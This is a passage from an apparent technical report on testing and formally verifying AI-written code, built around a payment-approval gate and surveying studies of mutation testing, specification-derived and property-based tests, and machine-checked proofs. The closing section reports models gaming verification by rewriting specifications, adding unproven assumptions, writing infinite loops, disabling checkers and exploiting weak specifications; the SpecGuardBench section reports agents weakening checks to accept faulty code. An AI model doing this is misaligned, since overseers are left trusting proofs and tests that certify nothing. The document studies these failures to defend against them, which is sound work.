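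### Giving the surviving mutants to a critic

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) measured how far a second stage of test writing can close the gaps. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote an initial test suite for a Python module, and the rule-based tool mutmut made the mutants. A critic model then received the exact code of each surviving mutant and wrote tests to kill it. This stage ended after four rounds, or earlier if two rounds in a row killed no new mutants. Each test either killed a mutant or didn't, so no model judged the tests.

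Otterson fixed the hypotheses and the analysis in advance. In the first experiment, each version of the process began with its own initial suite, and these suites varied a lot by chance. On one module with 69 mutants, five suites from the same prompt killed between 29 and 45. The second experiment removed this source of error by saving each initial suite and starting every version of the process from it. It used four modules, with five initial suites for each.

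With Claude Sonnet 5 as its own critic, the extra rounds killed an average of 78% of the mutants that had survived the initial suite, with an interval of 59% to 94%. The average was 99% on one module and 50% on another, where the critic killed five of the ten survivors every time. These averages may understate the effect slightly, because Otterson did not remove equivalent mutants. However, the mutants were made by fixed rules and shown to the critic one by one, which can't be done with faults that no one has thought of. The results from Sun and colleagues also suggest that subtler faults would be harder to catch.

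Otterson also tried GPT-5.6 Terra as the critic. In this pilot, it killed an average of 18 percentage points more of the survivors than Claude did (interval 4 to 35). More than half of its extra kills came from a single run in which one of Claude's replies broke a formatting rule and the next was cut off for length. Switching providers did not help in Sion and April's study, where GPT-5.5 caught 85.1% of the faults, no more than the original agent's own tests, while Claude caught 95.4% in a new conversation. Each study compared only one pair of models, so the differences could be due to the models' ability rather than the change of provider. As a first step, starting a new conversation has better support than switching providers.

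### An effect produced by an output limit

An earlier analysis of Otterson's first experiment had appeared to show that the critic from the other provider was far better than the Claude critic. It killed every mutant that the Claude critic killed, plus 217 more. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was supposedly 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

The software running the experiment had cut off Claude's replies at 16,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text). Claude wrote long replies, so some of its test files stopped partway through. The software rejected these incomplete files for reasons that seemed unrelated to the cutoff and recorded zero kills. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote much shorter replies and had no such limit.

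Otterson raised the limit, made the software report any reply that hit the limit, and reran the affected parts. One module, which had supplied 185 of the 217 kills, never produced a valid rerun and dropped out of the comparison. On another, a lead of 32 disappeared. The final difference was five mutants to none, which could easily be chance (p = 0.0625). All the automatic checks had missed the fault, which was found only when a sceptical review of the finished analysis looked into why those rounds had failed.

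Sion and April had a similar problem. Their software ran every test without supplying its inputs, so tests designed to run on a list of inputs failed on every program, including the correct one. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they first counted as invalid. The coding agent revealed the fault by replying that the errors came from the tests, not its code.

Anyone comparing agents or test suites can guard against both faults by making the usual check that every test passes on a correct program, and by having the software record crashes and truncated replies separately from failed tests. A very small p-value doesn't protect against either fault, because it rules out chance but not measurement errors.

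### Controls that the agent left out

None of these studies measures how often an agent's tests cover a control that the same agent left out of the code. The single €50 test that gave the two-line gate a perfect mutation score would also count as strong under Banik and colleagues' program. It would pass Leith's undo measure too, because it fails if someone undoes the change that introduced `transfer`.

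Sun and colleagues come closest to testing code that omits a required safety control, because some of their mutants lack a check that the correct fix contains. But they don't report results for those mutants separately, and the faults come from ordinary bug fixes. The programs in Sion and April's study already did everything that the hidden tests required. Konstantinou and colleagues used faulty code, but it came from short exercises with no approval steps or permissions to omit.

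Otterson's method, like Meta's ACH, discards any new test that fails on the delivered code, which would include the test that the owner of the two-line gate most needs.

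## How can tests be derived from the specification instead of from the code?

A tester who derives tests from R1 to R5 keeps a test even if it fails on the delivered code. R1 requires an approval token whether or not the agent wrote code to check for one, so a missing control makes the test fail.

### Working through R1 to R5

The tester first splits the specification into requirements that a program can break independently. R2 contains two, because a gate might check the payee but let a token work twice, or block reused tokens but not check the payee. Suppose the only test for R2 takes a token already used for a payment to Anna and attaches it to a payment to Boris. A gate that enforces only one half of R2 still refuses the payment, so the gate passes the test. R1 also splits in two, since a gate can apply the right threshold but still accept forged tokens.

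For each requirement, the tester then writes one case that must go through and one that the program must refuse.

| Requirement | Must go through | Must not go through |
|---|---|---|
| R1, threshold | €9,999 with no token | €10,000 with no token |
| R1, valid token | €10,000 with a token that a human issued | €10,000 with a made-up token |
| R2, single use | Two €12,000 transfers to Anna, with a token each | The second of two such transfers that share a token |
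| R2, payee | Anna's token on a transfer to Anna | Anna's token on a transfer to Boris |
| R3, no answer | €12,000 with a valid token while the approval service works | The same transfer while the service is down |

R4 adds a check of the log to every refusal in the last column.

The two-line gate, which has no control, passes all five cases in the middle column and fails all five in the last. A gate that refuses everything does the opposite, so the tester needs both columns.

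The amounts €9,999 and €10,000 are boundary values, the last amount on one side of a limit and the first on the other. A tester who used only €12,000 would not notice if the code wrongly used `>` instead of `>=` or wrongly set the threshold at €11,000.

Some faults appear only after several calls. Besides using one token twice, the tester can send Anna's token with a payment to Boris, which the gate should refuse, and then use the token to pay Anna. R2 permits this second payment because the token has not worked yet, but a gate that marks tokens as used before it compares payees will refuse it. The tester can also send two requests with the same token at the same time to see whether the approval service checks and marks the token in a single step.

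Besides staying silent, the service may fail by returning an error, replying after the gate has stopped waiting, or sending something unreadable. R3 covers only silence, but R1 covers the rest, because an unreadable reply does not establish that a token is valid. In each case the tester sends €12,000 and checks the bank balance as well as the returned value.

For R5, the tester lists every operation the program offers, such as refunds, scheduled payments and administrators' tools, and runs each one with a stand-in for the bank that records all payments. Any payment that did not come through `transfer` breaks R5. This catches a refund routine that reaches the bank under another name, which a text search for `bank.send` would miss. But the text search can find a routine the tester forgot to list, so both checks are useful.

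### What the tester gains from having the rules

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measures how much the specification contributes to the effectiveness of tests. Two models wrote eight small Python functions from short requests that left out some of the rules, such as what to do when a lower limit is greater than the upper one. A hidden set of handwritten tests found faults in 30 of the 48 drafts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for the functions under different instructions, taking the expected results from the request or the rules, not from the drafts.

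| What the tester had | Faulty drafts caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The request, and an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The request, and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The request and the rules in a paragraph | 27 |
| The request and a list of rules, with one test for each | 30 |

The design partly guarantees this result, because the tester with the rules knew things that the other testers could only guess, and the hidden tests checked those things. The more useful finding is that neither extra tests nor extra planning made up for the missing information. Haeri and Ghelichi had also written the tasks themselves, but they repeated the comparison on six tasks whose rules came from published standards, such as the checksum in a book's ISBN. On these tasks, the tester with the rules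 caught every fault, while the tester told only to try edge cases caught 32%.

The rules also prevented false alarms. On three functions with less obvious rules, tests written without the rules rejected correct code in a third of the checks, while tests written from the rules never did. One function converts a positive whole number into the letters of a spreadsheet column. All three times, the tester without the rules tried column 0 and assumed that it had to cause an error, which the specification does not require. A tester who knew only that the transfer gate handles payments might similarly assume that it must refuse a transfer of €0.

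A test derived from a rule can still miss a fault. One function had to reject any size below 1. The tester tried 0, which the code rejected, and so missed that the code accepted −1.

### Property-based tests

A property-based test states a rule that must hold for all inputs of some kind and checks it on many generated inputs. The tester writes the rule, called a property, and a generator that produces the inputs. For R1, the test could be:

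```
for any payee, any amount from 10000 up,
and any token that nobody issued:
    before = bank.total_sent()
    result = transfer(payee, amount, token)
    check result == REFUSED
    check bank.total_sent() == before
```

The tester does not have to work out an expected value for each input, because the same answer is right for all of them. Two more properties cover requirements that span several calls:

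- **R2:** The generator produces a random sequence of large transfers in which some tokens repeat and some name the wrong payee. Afterwards, the bank's record must show at most one large payment for each token, and that payment must have gone to the payee the token names.
- **R5:** The generator produces a random sequence of any operations the program offers. Every payment in the bank's record must match a call to `transfer` that returned SENT.

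When a property fails, the testing tool "shrinks" the input, simplifying it for as long as the test still fails. On the two-line gate, a failure at €734,218 would shrink to €10,000, the smallest amount the gate should have refused. The special-cased gate, which refuses only a €12,000 transfer with no token, fails the R1 property almost immediately.

Agents can write tests of this kind, but they make some characteristic mistakes. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. Each bug broke a documented rule, but most were hard to trigger with generic random inputs. The best of nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of them from the documentation. Bugs that involved several calls were the hardest to find. The eight models in the original comparison found 51% of those on average, compared with 66% of bugs that depended on a single condition.

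In the failures that Jing and colleagues examined, the property was often right but the generator never produced an input that would have violated it. In 31% of cases the agent had told the tool to discard those inputs, and in another 31% it had chosen too narrow a range. An agent could make the same mistake with the gate by discarding large transfers without a token as "invalid input", which would leave R1 untested.

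The wording of the request also affected how many bugs Claude Opus 4.8 found. When asked for a test that fails, it usually stopped after exposing one bug and found 39% of them overall. It found 81% when told to write property-based tests and cover the whole documentation.

Agents can also invent properties. Haeri and Ghelichi had a model write property-based tests from the short requests alone. The tests caught 28 of the 30 faulty drafts, but two of the 15 sets of tests rejected a correct Roman numeral converter because they required an error for "IIII", which the specification allows.

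### What a long run of passes proves

If the inputs are independent random draws, a long run without failures puts an upper limit on how often the program fails. Let p be the probability that a random input fails. The chance that n draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, derives the usual rule by looking for the largest p at which this chance is still 5%:

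(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n passes and no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This upper limit is 0.03% if 10,000 random transfers all pass, and 1.5% if the tool tries only 200 inputs, as in *PBT-Bench*, and they all pass.

The bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the inputs. Suppose the tester draws amounts evenly from €1 to €1,000,000, all without a token, and the agent wrote `>` instead of `>=`. Only an amount of exactly €10,000 exposes the fault, so the chance that a run of 10,000 draws finds it is

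1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The other 99% of runs pass, and the tester correctly concludes that fewer than 0.03% of such transfers go wrong. The real figure is 0.0001%, so a tester would need about three million draws to have a 95% chance of finding the fault. Its rarity among random amounts gives no protection, because anyone who knows about it can send €10,000 as often as they like.

A better generator solves this particular problem. If half of its draws come from €9,999, €10,000 and €10,001, then 50 draws will find the fault with a probability of about 99.99%. But the 3/n bound then applies to this artificial mixture of amounts and no longer directly to customers' payments.

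Concentrating tests in this way is not always worthwhile. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared random sampling with testing that divides the inputs into groups and tries some from each. Counterintuitively, they found that dividing the inputs helped little. The gate is a good case for dividing them, because a mistake is likely at one particular amount, which is given in R1.

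The specification doesn't help testers find a fault that depends on an arbitrary input. Suppose the agent left in a debugging shortcut that approves any payment to one payee, whose name is a meaningless string of 12 lower-case letters. There are about 95 quadrillion such strings, so a million random ones would have about a one in 95 billion chance of including the right one. Testing boundary values wouldn't find it either, but someone who read the code would see the string at once.

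### Reading the specification before the code

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages and tested only behaviour described there. It produced 984 bug reports. The researchers excluded the fifth that a model had scored lowest, reviewed a sample of 50 from the rest, and judged 56% of the sample to be valid. Some of the bugs were serious enough for maintainers to act on. For example, NumPy's maintainers merged a fix for a random-number function that sometimes returned negative values, which should have been impossible.

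The agent could not tell a bug from an unusual design decision. It reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, because calendars differ. The two reviewers also often disagreed with each other at first, and their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Code and comments are a reasonable source of properties for an old library, where they record what people have long relied on, but in a program that an agent has just written, they record only what the agent did. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, therefore had an agent write properties in plain language from the specification before it could open the code. The agent then read the code to look for inputs that might violate those properties. It could revise the properties at this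 stage, but it was not to treat the code as the standard.

They tried this on 25 web applications that Claude models had built from written product requirements, and compared it with a version of Maaz and colleagues' agent that saw only the code. Both testers used Claude Opus 5. A third agent, also running Claude Opus 5, decided which failures exposed real bugs, without knowing which tester had written each failing test. Two of the researchers checked 25 of its decisions and agreed with all of them.

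The agent that started from the specification found 126 bugs and the other found 113. This lead could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and it disappeared when Shukla and colleagues added up three runs of each agent (369 and 379 bugs). The specification-first agent also wrote far fewer tests (566 compared with 1,384), but its instructions told it to concentrate on a few important properties.

The finding that the agents caught different bugs did hold up. Only 70 of the 169 bugs in the main comparison were found by both agents. Of the bugs that only the code-driven agent found, 49% involved badly handled input, such as a shop that crashed when the quantity was not a number, compared with 16% of those that only the specification-first agent found. Most of the bugs that only the specification-first agent found were wrong results or states that the requirements ruled out.

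One of those finds was a missing control. A program for managing source code accepted two changes to the same branch at once, reported success for both and kept only one. Under the requirements, accepted changes had to stay in the history. The code-driven agent had also tested simultaneous requests, but only on functions whose documentation mentioned some protection. The faulty function had neither a lock nor a comment about one, so that agent did not test it.

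Another bug involved a permission in a chat application. The requirements said that members with the right to remove others could remove anyone who did not outrank them. The program checked this rule twice, once to decide whether to show the "kick" button and once to carry out the removal. For two members of equal rank, it hid the button but allowed the removal. Both agents noticed the mismatch. The removal check was correct, but the code-driven agent proposed changing it to match the button. The other agent proposed changing the button.

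The same could happen to the payment program if its screen required approval only for payments above €10,000 but its gate also required it for payments of exactly €10,000. A test that compared the two would reveal the inconsistency, but the tester would need R1 to know which to correct.

These results don't support ignoring the code altogether. Shukla and colleagues also compared an agent that had to settle its list of properties from the specification alone with one that took its properties from the code alone. The first found 78 bugs and the second 117, with 37 in common. Reading the code suggests inputs that no requirement mentions. For example, if the gate stored amounts as 32-bit numbers, €3 billion could turn into a negative amount, which is below €10,000 and so would need no token.

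The order of reading made less difference on *PBT-Bench*. Shukla and colleagues first rewrote the benchmark's documentation because the original sometimes revealed the bugs. Their agent then found 321 of the 365 bugs, and the code-driven agent found 309. Here both agents had the documentation, which describes individual functions and so is much closer to the code than a list of product requirements.

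### Checks that accept whatever the specification permits

A test derived from a requirement can be too weak, or it can demand more than the requirement does. *SpecGuardBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures both errors. In it, Zhong, Chen and colleagues asked agents to write faithful checks, which make neither error.

The researchers started with 30 features from 13 open-source Python projects. Claude Opus 5 split each feature's description into separate requirements, copying the wording instead of inferring it from the code. For each requirement, it then wrote a faulty version of the feature that broke only that requirement. The researchers kept a faulty version only if it passed the project's original tests and behaved differently from the correct code on some input. GPT-5.6 Sol also had to confirm, by a majority of three votes, that the faulty version broke only the intended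 requirement. This produced 291 requirements. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them by hand and confirmed the models' verdicts on 98%.

The faulty versions also served as the permitted alternatives. A gate that never logs its refusals violates R4 but satisfies R1, so a faithful check of R1 must accept it. Each of the 291 requirements has at least one such alternative, which satisfies that requirement but violates a neighbouring one.

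One requirement from the astronomy library astropy was that a function must raise an error unless its input is text, a cosmological model or nothing. The faulty version accepted numbers, and the project's tests never used a number as input. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a faithful check that required the error for every forbidden kind of input. The check left the permitted kinds untested because the requirement does not specify what should happen to them.

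Each agent received one requirement, the project and a reference implementation. The reference was correct, but the agents did not know that. Their instructions told them to follow the requirement. The researchers later repeated the experiment on 100 of the requirements, using the faulty version as the reference. The last column of the table shows how the share of faithful checks changed for those 100.

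| Model | Caught the fault | Rejected correct code | Faithful | Faithful, with correct → faulty reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | 52% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | 52% → 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | 68% → 39% |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol caught more faults than GLM-5.3 but also rejected correct code more often, so the two tied. Most benchmarks for test writing count only the faults caught, so they would have ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first.

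An owner should expect to catch a larger share of ordinary bugs than of the benchmark's faults, because every fault in the benchmark had already got past a project's own tests. The shares of faithful checks are upper limits, because a check that passed might still reject a correct version that the researchers did not have.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues also investigated why agents missed faults. They took the checks that had accepted a faulty version and ran them on inputs known to expose the fault. About two thirds of GPT-5.6 Sol's checks then caught it, so they had only lacked the right input. Roughly three quarters of the checks from Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still accepted the faulty version, so they were too weak even with the right input.

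Every agent lost between 19 and 31 percentage points when its reference was faulty. Many of the checks rejected the code that the agent had as its reference. When this happened, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always concluded that their check was wrong, and often ended up with one that accepted the fault. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always concluded that the code was wrong. They still caught about as many faults as before, but their checks included extra requirements and rejected the correct version much more often.

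Claude Opus 5 was affected most. On the 100 requirements, its checks accepted the faulty version 67 times and the correct version 69 times. A pass on such a check is almost no evidence that the code is correct. By Bayes' rule, it would raise a prior probability of correctness of 70% to about 71%.

An agent asked to write acceptance tests for finished code is in the same position, since it can see code that may be faulty. Telling the agent to follow the specification was not enough in this experiment. Haeri and Ghelichi withheld the code from the tester, and Shukla and colleagues withheld it until the first list of properties was written. Either precaution is easy to apply to the gate, because someone can write the tests for R1 to R5 before the agent starts work.

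Few requirements in *SpecGuardBench* resemble R2. Nearly half concern the value a single call returns, while only two concern the order of events and five compare separate runs. *PBT-Bench* suggests that agents would do worse on requirements that involve several calls.

### Requirements with more than one reading

Sometimes the tester cannot tell what the specification permits. R3 requires the program to refuse "the transfer" if the approval service does not answer. Suppose someone sends €50 while the service is down. The gate in the first section sends the money, because it never contacts the service for small amounts. Another programmer might read R3 as requiring the program to refuse every transfer during an outage. Whether the correct result is set to SENT or REFUSED, one of the two gates would fail the test. A test faithful to the specification has to leave this case out until the owner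 chooses a reading.

R2 has a similar gap. If the approval service accepts a token and the bank then fails to send the money, R2 doesn't define whether the token has "worked", so it is unclear whether the caller can use it again. This matters for safety because a bank that reports a failure may still have sent the payment.

Agents can do much better when they ask the owner about missing requirements. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from paid software jobs on the freelance site Upwork. Each began with an incomplete request, and a model that knew the full requirements played the client. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the acceptance tests on 6% of tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could ask unlimited questions before starting, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The 6% figure exaggerates the effect of unclear rules, because the missing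 information included details such as how the tests would call the program. But the 26-point gap between asking questions and having the full requirements suggests that agents fail to ask about, or misunderstand, much of what matters.

Other checks are too strict because they fix a detail that the specification leaves open. R4 requires a log entry for each refusal but doesn't prescribe its wording, so a test that searches the log for "refused" will fail a gate that writes "declined". Farinha's eight-character passwords caused failures of this kind. A tester can find such checks by running them on two correct programs written in different ways. Li, Wang and colleagues did this for all 100 tasks, and their tests accepted both correct versions. The tests also rejected a third version that deliberately violated one requirement, but each task had about five requirements, so the tests for most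 requirements were not tried against a violation.

A requirement that nobody wrote down is harder to notice than an ambiguous one. In *Faults of Omission*, the tester Brian Marick (2000) distinguishes omissions in the code from omissions in the design and requirements. Tests derived from R1 to R5 can reveal a control that the agent left out of the code, but not one that the owner left out of the requirements. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input from their specifications, the tests caught 6 of the 30 faulty drafts instead of all 30. They describe this as a graceful decline because the remaining tests were still accurate. But if those tests all pass, an owner who doesn't know that a rule is missing gets no warning.

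R1 to R5 already have two omissions of this kind, split payments and tokens without an amount. One way to look for others is to write a property that rules out what the owner fears, and test it on a gate that meets all five requirements. For example, the property might be that no payee receives €10,000 or more in one day without a human's approval. A generator of transfer sequences will soon break this property, and the failure might shrink to one transfer of €9,999 and another of €1. The gate did what R1 requires, so the owner has to change R1.

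## What does a machine-checked proof add?

Random tests would almost certainly miss the debugging shortcut that approves every payment to one payee, but a program verifier can rule it out without trying any names. A verifier is software that uses logical reasoning to check whether code meets a formal specification on every input the specification allows. If the check succeeds, the result is a machine-checked proof.

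### R1 as a formal specification

The formal specification of a function usually has two parts. The precondition states what must be true before the function runs, and the postcondition states what the function guarantees when it finishes. In a notation close to that of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, R1 could look like this:

```
function transfer(payee, amount, token) returns (result)
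    requires amount > 0
    ensures amount >= 10000 and not old(valid(token, payee))
            ==> result == REFUSED and bank.sent == old(bank.sent)
```

The word `requires` introduces the precondition and `ensures` the postcondition. The arrow `==>` means "implies", `old` refers to the state before the call, and `bank.sent` is the total that the bank has paid out. `valid` is a predicate (a true-or-false condition) that is true if a human issued the token for this payee and nobody has used it. In words, if the amount is at least €10,000 and the token was not valid before the call, the function returns REFUSED and no money moves.

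The `old` around `valid` is easy to forget. A successful transfer uses up its token, so the token is invalid afterwards. Without `old`, the postcondition would hold only if the gate refused every large transfer, including properly approved ones, so the correct gate would fail verification.

The verifier examines each path through the code. For amounts below €10,000, the "if" part of the postcondition is false, so there is nothing to prove. If `redeem` returns anything other than "valid", the gate returns REFUSED without contacting the bank. If `redeem` returns "valid", the gate sends the money, so the verifier must establish that the token was valid, relying on a postcondition of `redeem` that guarantees it returns "valid" only for valid tokens. That completes the proof for every payee, amount and token. If the agent wrote `>` instead of `>=`, a transfer of exactly €10,000 with no token would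 reach `bank.send` and the proof would fail. It would also fail for the two-line gate and for the debugging shortcut.

Dafny and Verus, which verifies Rust code, work largely automatically. Such tools turn the code and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) explains. In Lean, a person or a model builds the proof step by step and the computer checks it. Automatic verifiers often need hints too. For example, to verify a function that adds up a payee's payments in a loop, the verifier needs a statement that remains true on every pass.

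### Specifications that a gate with no control would meet

A vacuous specification is one so weak that wrong code satisfies it. This postcondition looks like a safety rule:

```
    ensures result == REFUSED ==> bank.sent == old(bank.sent)
```

The two-line gate satisfies it, because that gate never returns REFUSED. A precondition can also make the specification too weak. If the specification has `requires amount < 10000`, the proof covers only small transfers, which never needed approval.

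A gate that refuses every transfer satisfies the full version of R1. Like a set of tests, a formal specification also has to require that approved transfers succeed, which takes a second postcondition. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *claimcheck*. If a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

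### What the proof takes for granted

A proof of R1 shows that the code follows the rule as written for every input that meets the precondition. It does not prevent split payments, because R1 doesn't cover them.

The approval service may run on another company's computers, where the verifier can't examine its code. The postcondition of `redeem` is then an axiom, which the verifier assumes is true. If the real service sometimes returns "valid" for a used token, the code will send the money even though the proof succeeded.

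In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had to make many assumptions of this kind. They wrote formal specifications and proofs for the 500 repairs to real Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. Proving every function that a repair calls was infeasible, so they described the unchanged functions with axioms. They tested each axiom by running the real function on many inputs, and rejected the axiom if any result contradicted it.

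The verified code may also differ from the code that runs. *SWE-Proof* uses three verifiers that can't check the projects' ordinary Python directly, so it verifies a rewritten version of each repair and compares that version with the real function on at least 100,000 generated inputs. If those inputs were independent random draws, the two versions could agree on all 100,000 and still disagree on up to 0.003% of such inputs. This comparison would probably miss a debugging shortcut that existed only in the Python version. Language models also compared the two versions step by step, which is more likely to reveal such a shortcut.

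The way a program stores numbers can cause another mismatch. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) points out that Dafny's usual whole numbers have no upper limit, while Verus has to account for numbers of fixed size. A Dafny proof of R1 would therefore hold for a transfer of €3 billion even if the deployed program stores amounts in 32 bits and would let that transfer through.

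### What "verified" means in practice

Calling a program "verified" may mean only that the verifier accepted it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether the verifier accepted the program, whether the proof refers to the separately written specification, and whether that specification captures what the user asked for.

A reproduction of an earlier research pipeline, using Claude Opus 4.7, wrote programs in Dafny and converted them to Python. On HumanEval, with ten attempts at each of 164 short exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that mentioned a predicate or function from the specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition. On two harder sets of exercises, the shares with such a postcondition were 2.7% and 2.3%.

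The pipeline's example prompt explains much of this, because it contained no postcondition, only a list of expected results for particular inputs. Dafny assumes those results while checking the proof and tests them only when the program runs. So for most of the programs, Dafny had proved little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. The two-line gate could pass such a check. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting acceptance alone, not the pipeline.

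They also warn that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is vacuous. The postcondition for R1 would fail their check if it spelled out what makes a token valid instead of using the predicate `valid`, even though it would mean the same thing. A postcondition that used an always-true predicate would pass. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of meaningful proofs. But a program with no postcondition has no proven guarantee about its results in general, so at most 5.3% of the accepted HumanEval programs had such a guarantee.

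Requiring the reference doesn't solve the problem. Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline, VCG, rejects any component without one, yet on two sets of Rust exercises, 11.48% and 14.82% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Some of those failures could come from the translation into Rust or from the tests, but weak specifications are another likely cause. In an example from the paper, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the predicate only requires a result of zero or more, so a function that always returns 0 would pass verification.

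A correct program can also have an inadequate specification. On the second set of exercises, VCG produced 1,316 programs that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) also passed a set of checks that included running the postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs. Most of the others may be correct, but their proofs are not good evidence that they are.

### Attacking a specification from both sides

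Ma and colleagues put each *SWE-Proof* specification through a series of checks called gates. The verifier must accept the repaired code and reject the original faulty code. It must also reject most mutants of the repaired code. This last check amounts to a mutation score that uses the verifier instead of tests.

Language models then try to show that the specification is too strong by finding an input on which it disagrees with the project's correct code. A €12,000 transfer with a valid token would expose this flaw in the version of R1 without `old`. They also try to show that the specification is too weak by writing a wrong program that still verifies. The two-line gate would succeed against the rule that only restricts refusals. Any successful attempt sends the specification back for revision. The models also write sets of correct and faulty programs, and the verifier has to accept the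 correct ones and reject the faulty ones. Anyone can rerun these sets later, so the evidence doesn't rest only on a model's opinion.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 tasks with different kinds of help.

| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The description of the problem | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
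| The location of the repair | 88.2% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The ranges cover the three verifiers. With a correct formal specification, the average was 95.1%, about ten points above the unaided agent. About three of those points could come from learning which functions to change. The specifications also contained information the agent could not have obtained otherwise, because their author had seen the developers' repair and the hidden tests, though a further check removed specifications that gave away the repair. Since structured English did slightly better than formal notation, most of the gain in passing tests seems to come from knowing exactly what the code must do.

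The advantage of formal notation comes when someone checks the finished code. With formal specifications, an average of 94.2% of tasks produced code that passed the hidden tests and verified against the specification. With structured English, 80.0% passed the tests and an audit by language models. The two figures use different standards, because the language models looked for any test that the developers' repair passed and the agent's failed, while the verifier checked the code only against the specification.

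The same kind of audit rejected nearly a third of the unaided agent's repairs that had passed the hidden tests. The agent's repairs passed those tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks, but passed both the tests and the audit on only 58.2%. Ma and colleagues describe the difference as about a quarter of the repairs that passed, but it is 26.8% of all tasks. The audit may overstate the number of real faults, because a repair can differ from the developers' version in ways that the task leaves open. Yao and colleagues tested other agents on the same benchmark, counted only violations of the task description, and rejected 7.6% of successful runs.

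Specifications that the agent wrote itself brought no improvement. When writing one was the whole task, 56% passed an audit by three language models. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of cases, was covering only part of the required behaviour. For example, a specification for a payment program might define `transfer` perfectly but omit refunds. Among specifications written alongside a repair, 92% failed the audit when the repair failed the hidden tests, compared with 51% when it passed. Harder tasks could cause both kinds of failure, so this doesn't show that a better specification would have made the repair pass.

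### Reading the specification back in English

An owner who can't read formal notation needs another way to compare a specification with the requirement. Amster and colleagues have one model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. For the vacuous rule above, the translation might be "When the function refuses a transfer, no money leaves the bank." A reader who compares this with R1 can easily see that it doesn't mention approval tokens.

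The first model translates the specification without seeing the requirement, because otherwise it might repeat the requirement instead of describing what the specification says. In one test, a function was supposed to remove the front element of a list, but its specification removed the last element. The first model translated the specification correctly, and the second model flagged the mismatch.

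This method caught 94.5% of the defective specifications of textbook Dafny programs and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones. A single model that had the same guidance but saw the requirement and the formal text together caught 92.3% and accepted 85.6%. On Lean statements, the two-step method accepted more of the faithful ones than the single model did but caught fewer of the defective ones (88.4% compared with 95.9%). When the second model also saw the formal text, the two-step method's advantage almost disappeared with the strongest model. Most of the defects were deliberate changes to a correct pair of requirement and formal text, such as a reversed condition, and may be easier to notice than the omissions in agents' own specifications.

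The Dafny examples also show why such a check is needed, since all 182 defective pairs pass verification. The benchmark's defective pairs were selected because they pass, so this figure doesn't measure how often defective pairs pass in general.

### Proofs that change the question

An agent that can't prove its code correct may change what it has to prove. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a small model trained to write Verus proofs. The model's most common way of cheating was to alter the specification, for example by turning postconditions into preconditions, so that the verifier assumed what it should have proved. The model also added statements that made the verifier accept a claim without proof, and it wrote infinite loops. Code after an infinite loop never runs, so the verifier could accept any claim about the final result.

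The researchers rejected these proofs automatically by comparing fingerprints of each function's specification from before and after the model's work, and by searching for new assumptions. Verus now also requires evidence that every loop ends. Without these checks, the model cheated more and more during training.

Bursuc and colleagues used similar checks in their benchmark for vericoding, in which a model writes code together with a proof that the code meets a given formal specification. They prevented the model from changing the specification and rejected answers that switched off the proof checker. They also worried that a model might open a comment before the specification and close it afterwards, which would make the verifier ignore the specification, but no model did this.

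A locked specification can still be a bad one. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another source. The models had solved the problem they were given, but not the intended one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a model that learned during training to seek out this kind of weakness. Some specifications barely restricted the result, and others included a helper function that computed the answer. The model earned full marks on both without changing the specifications, so comparing fingerprints would not have caught it.

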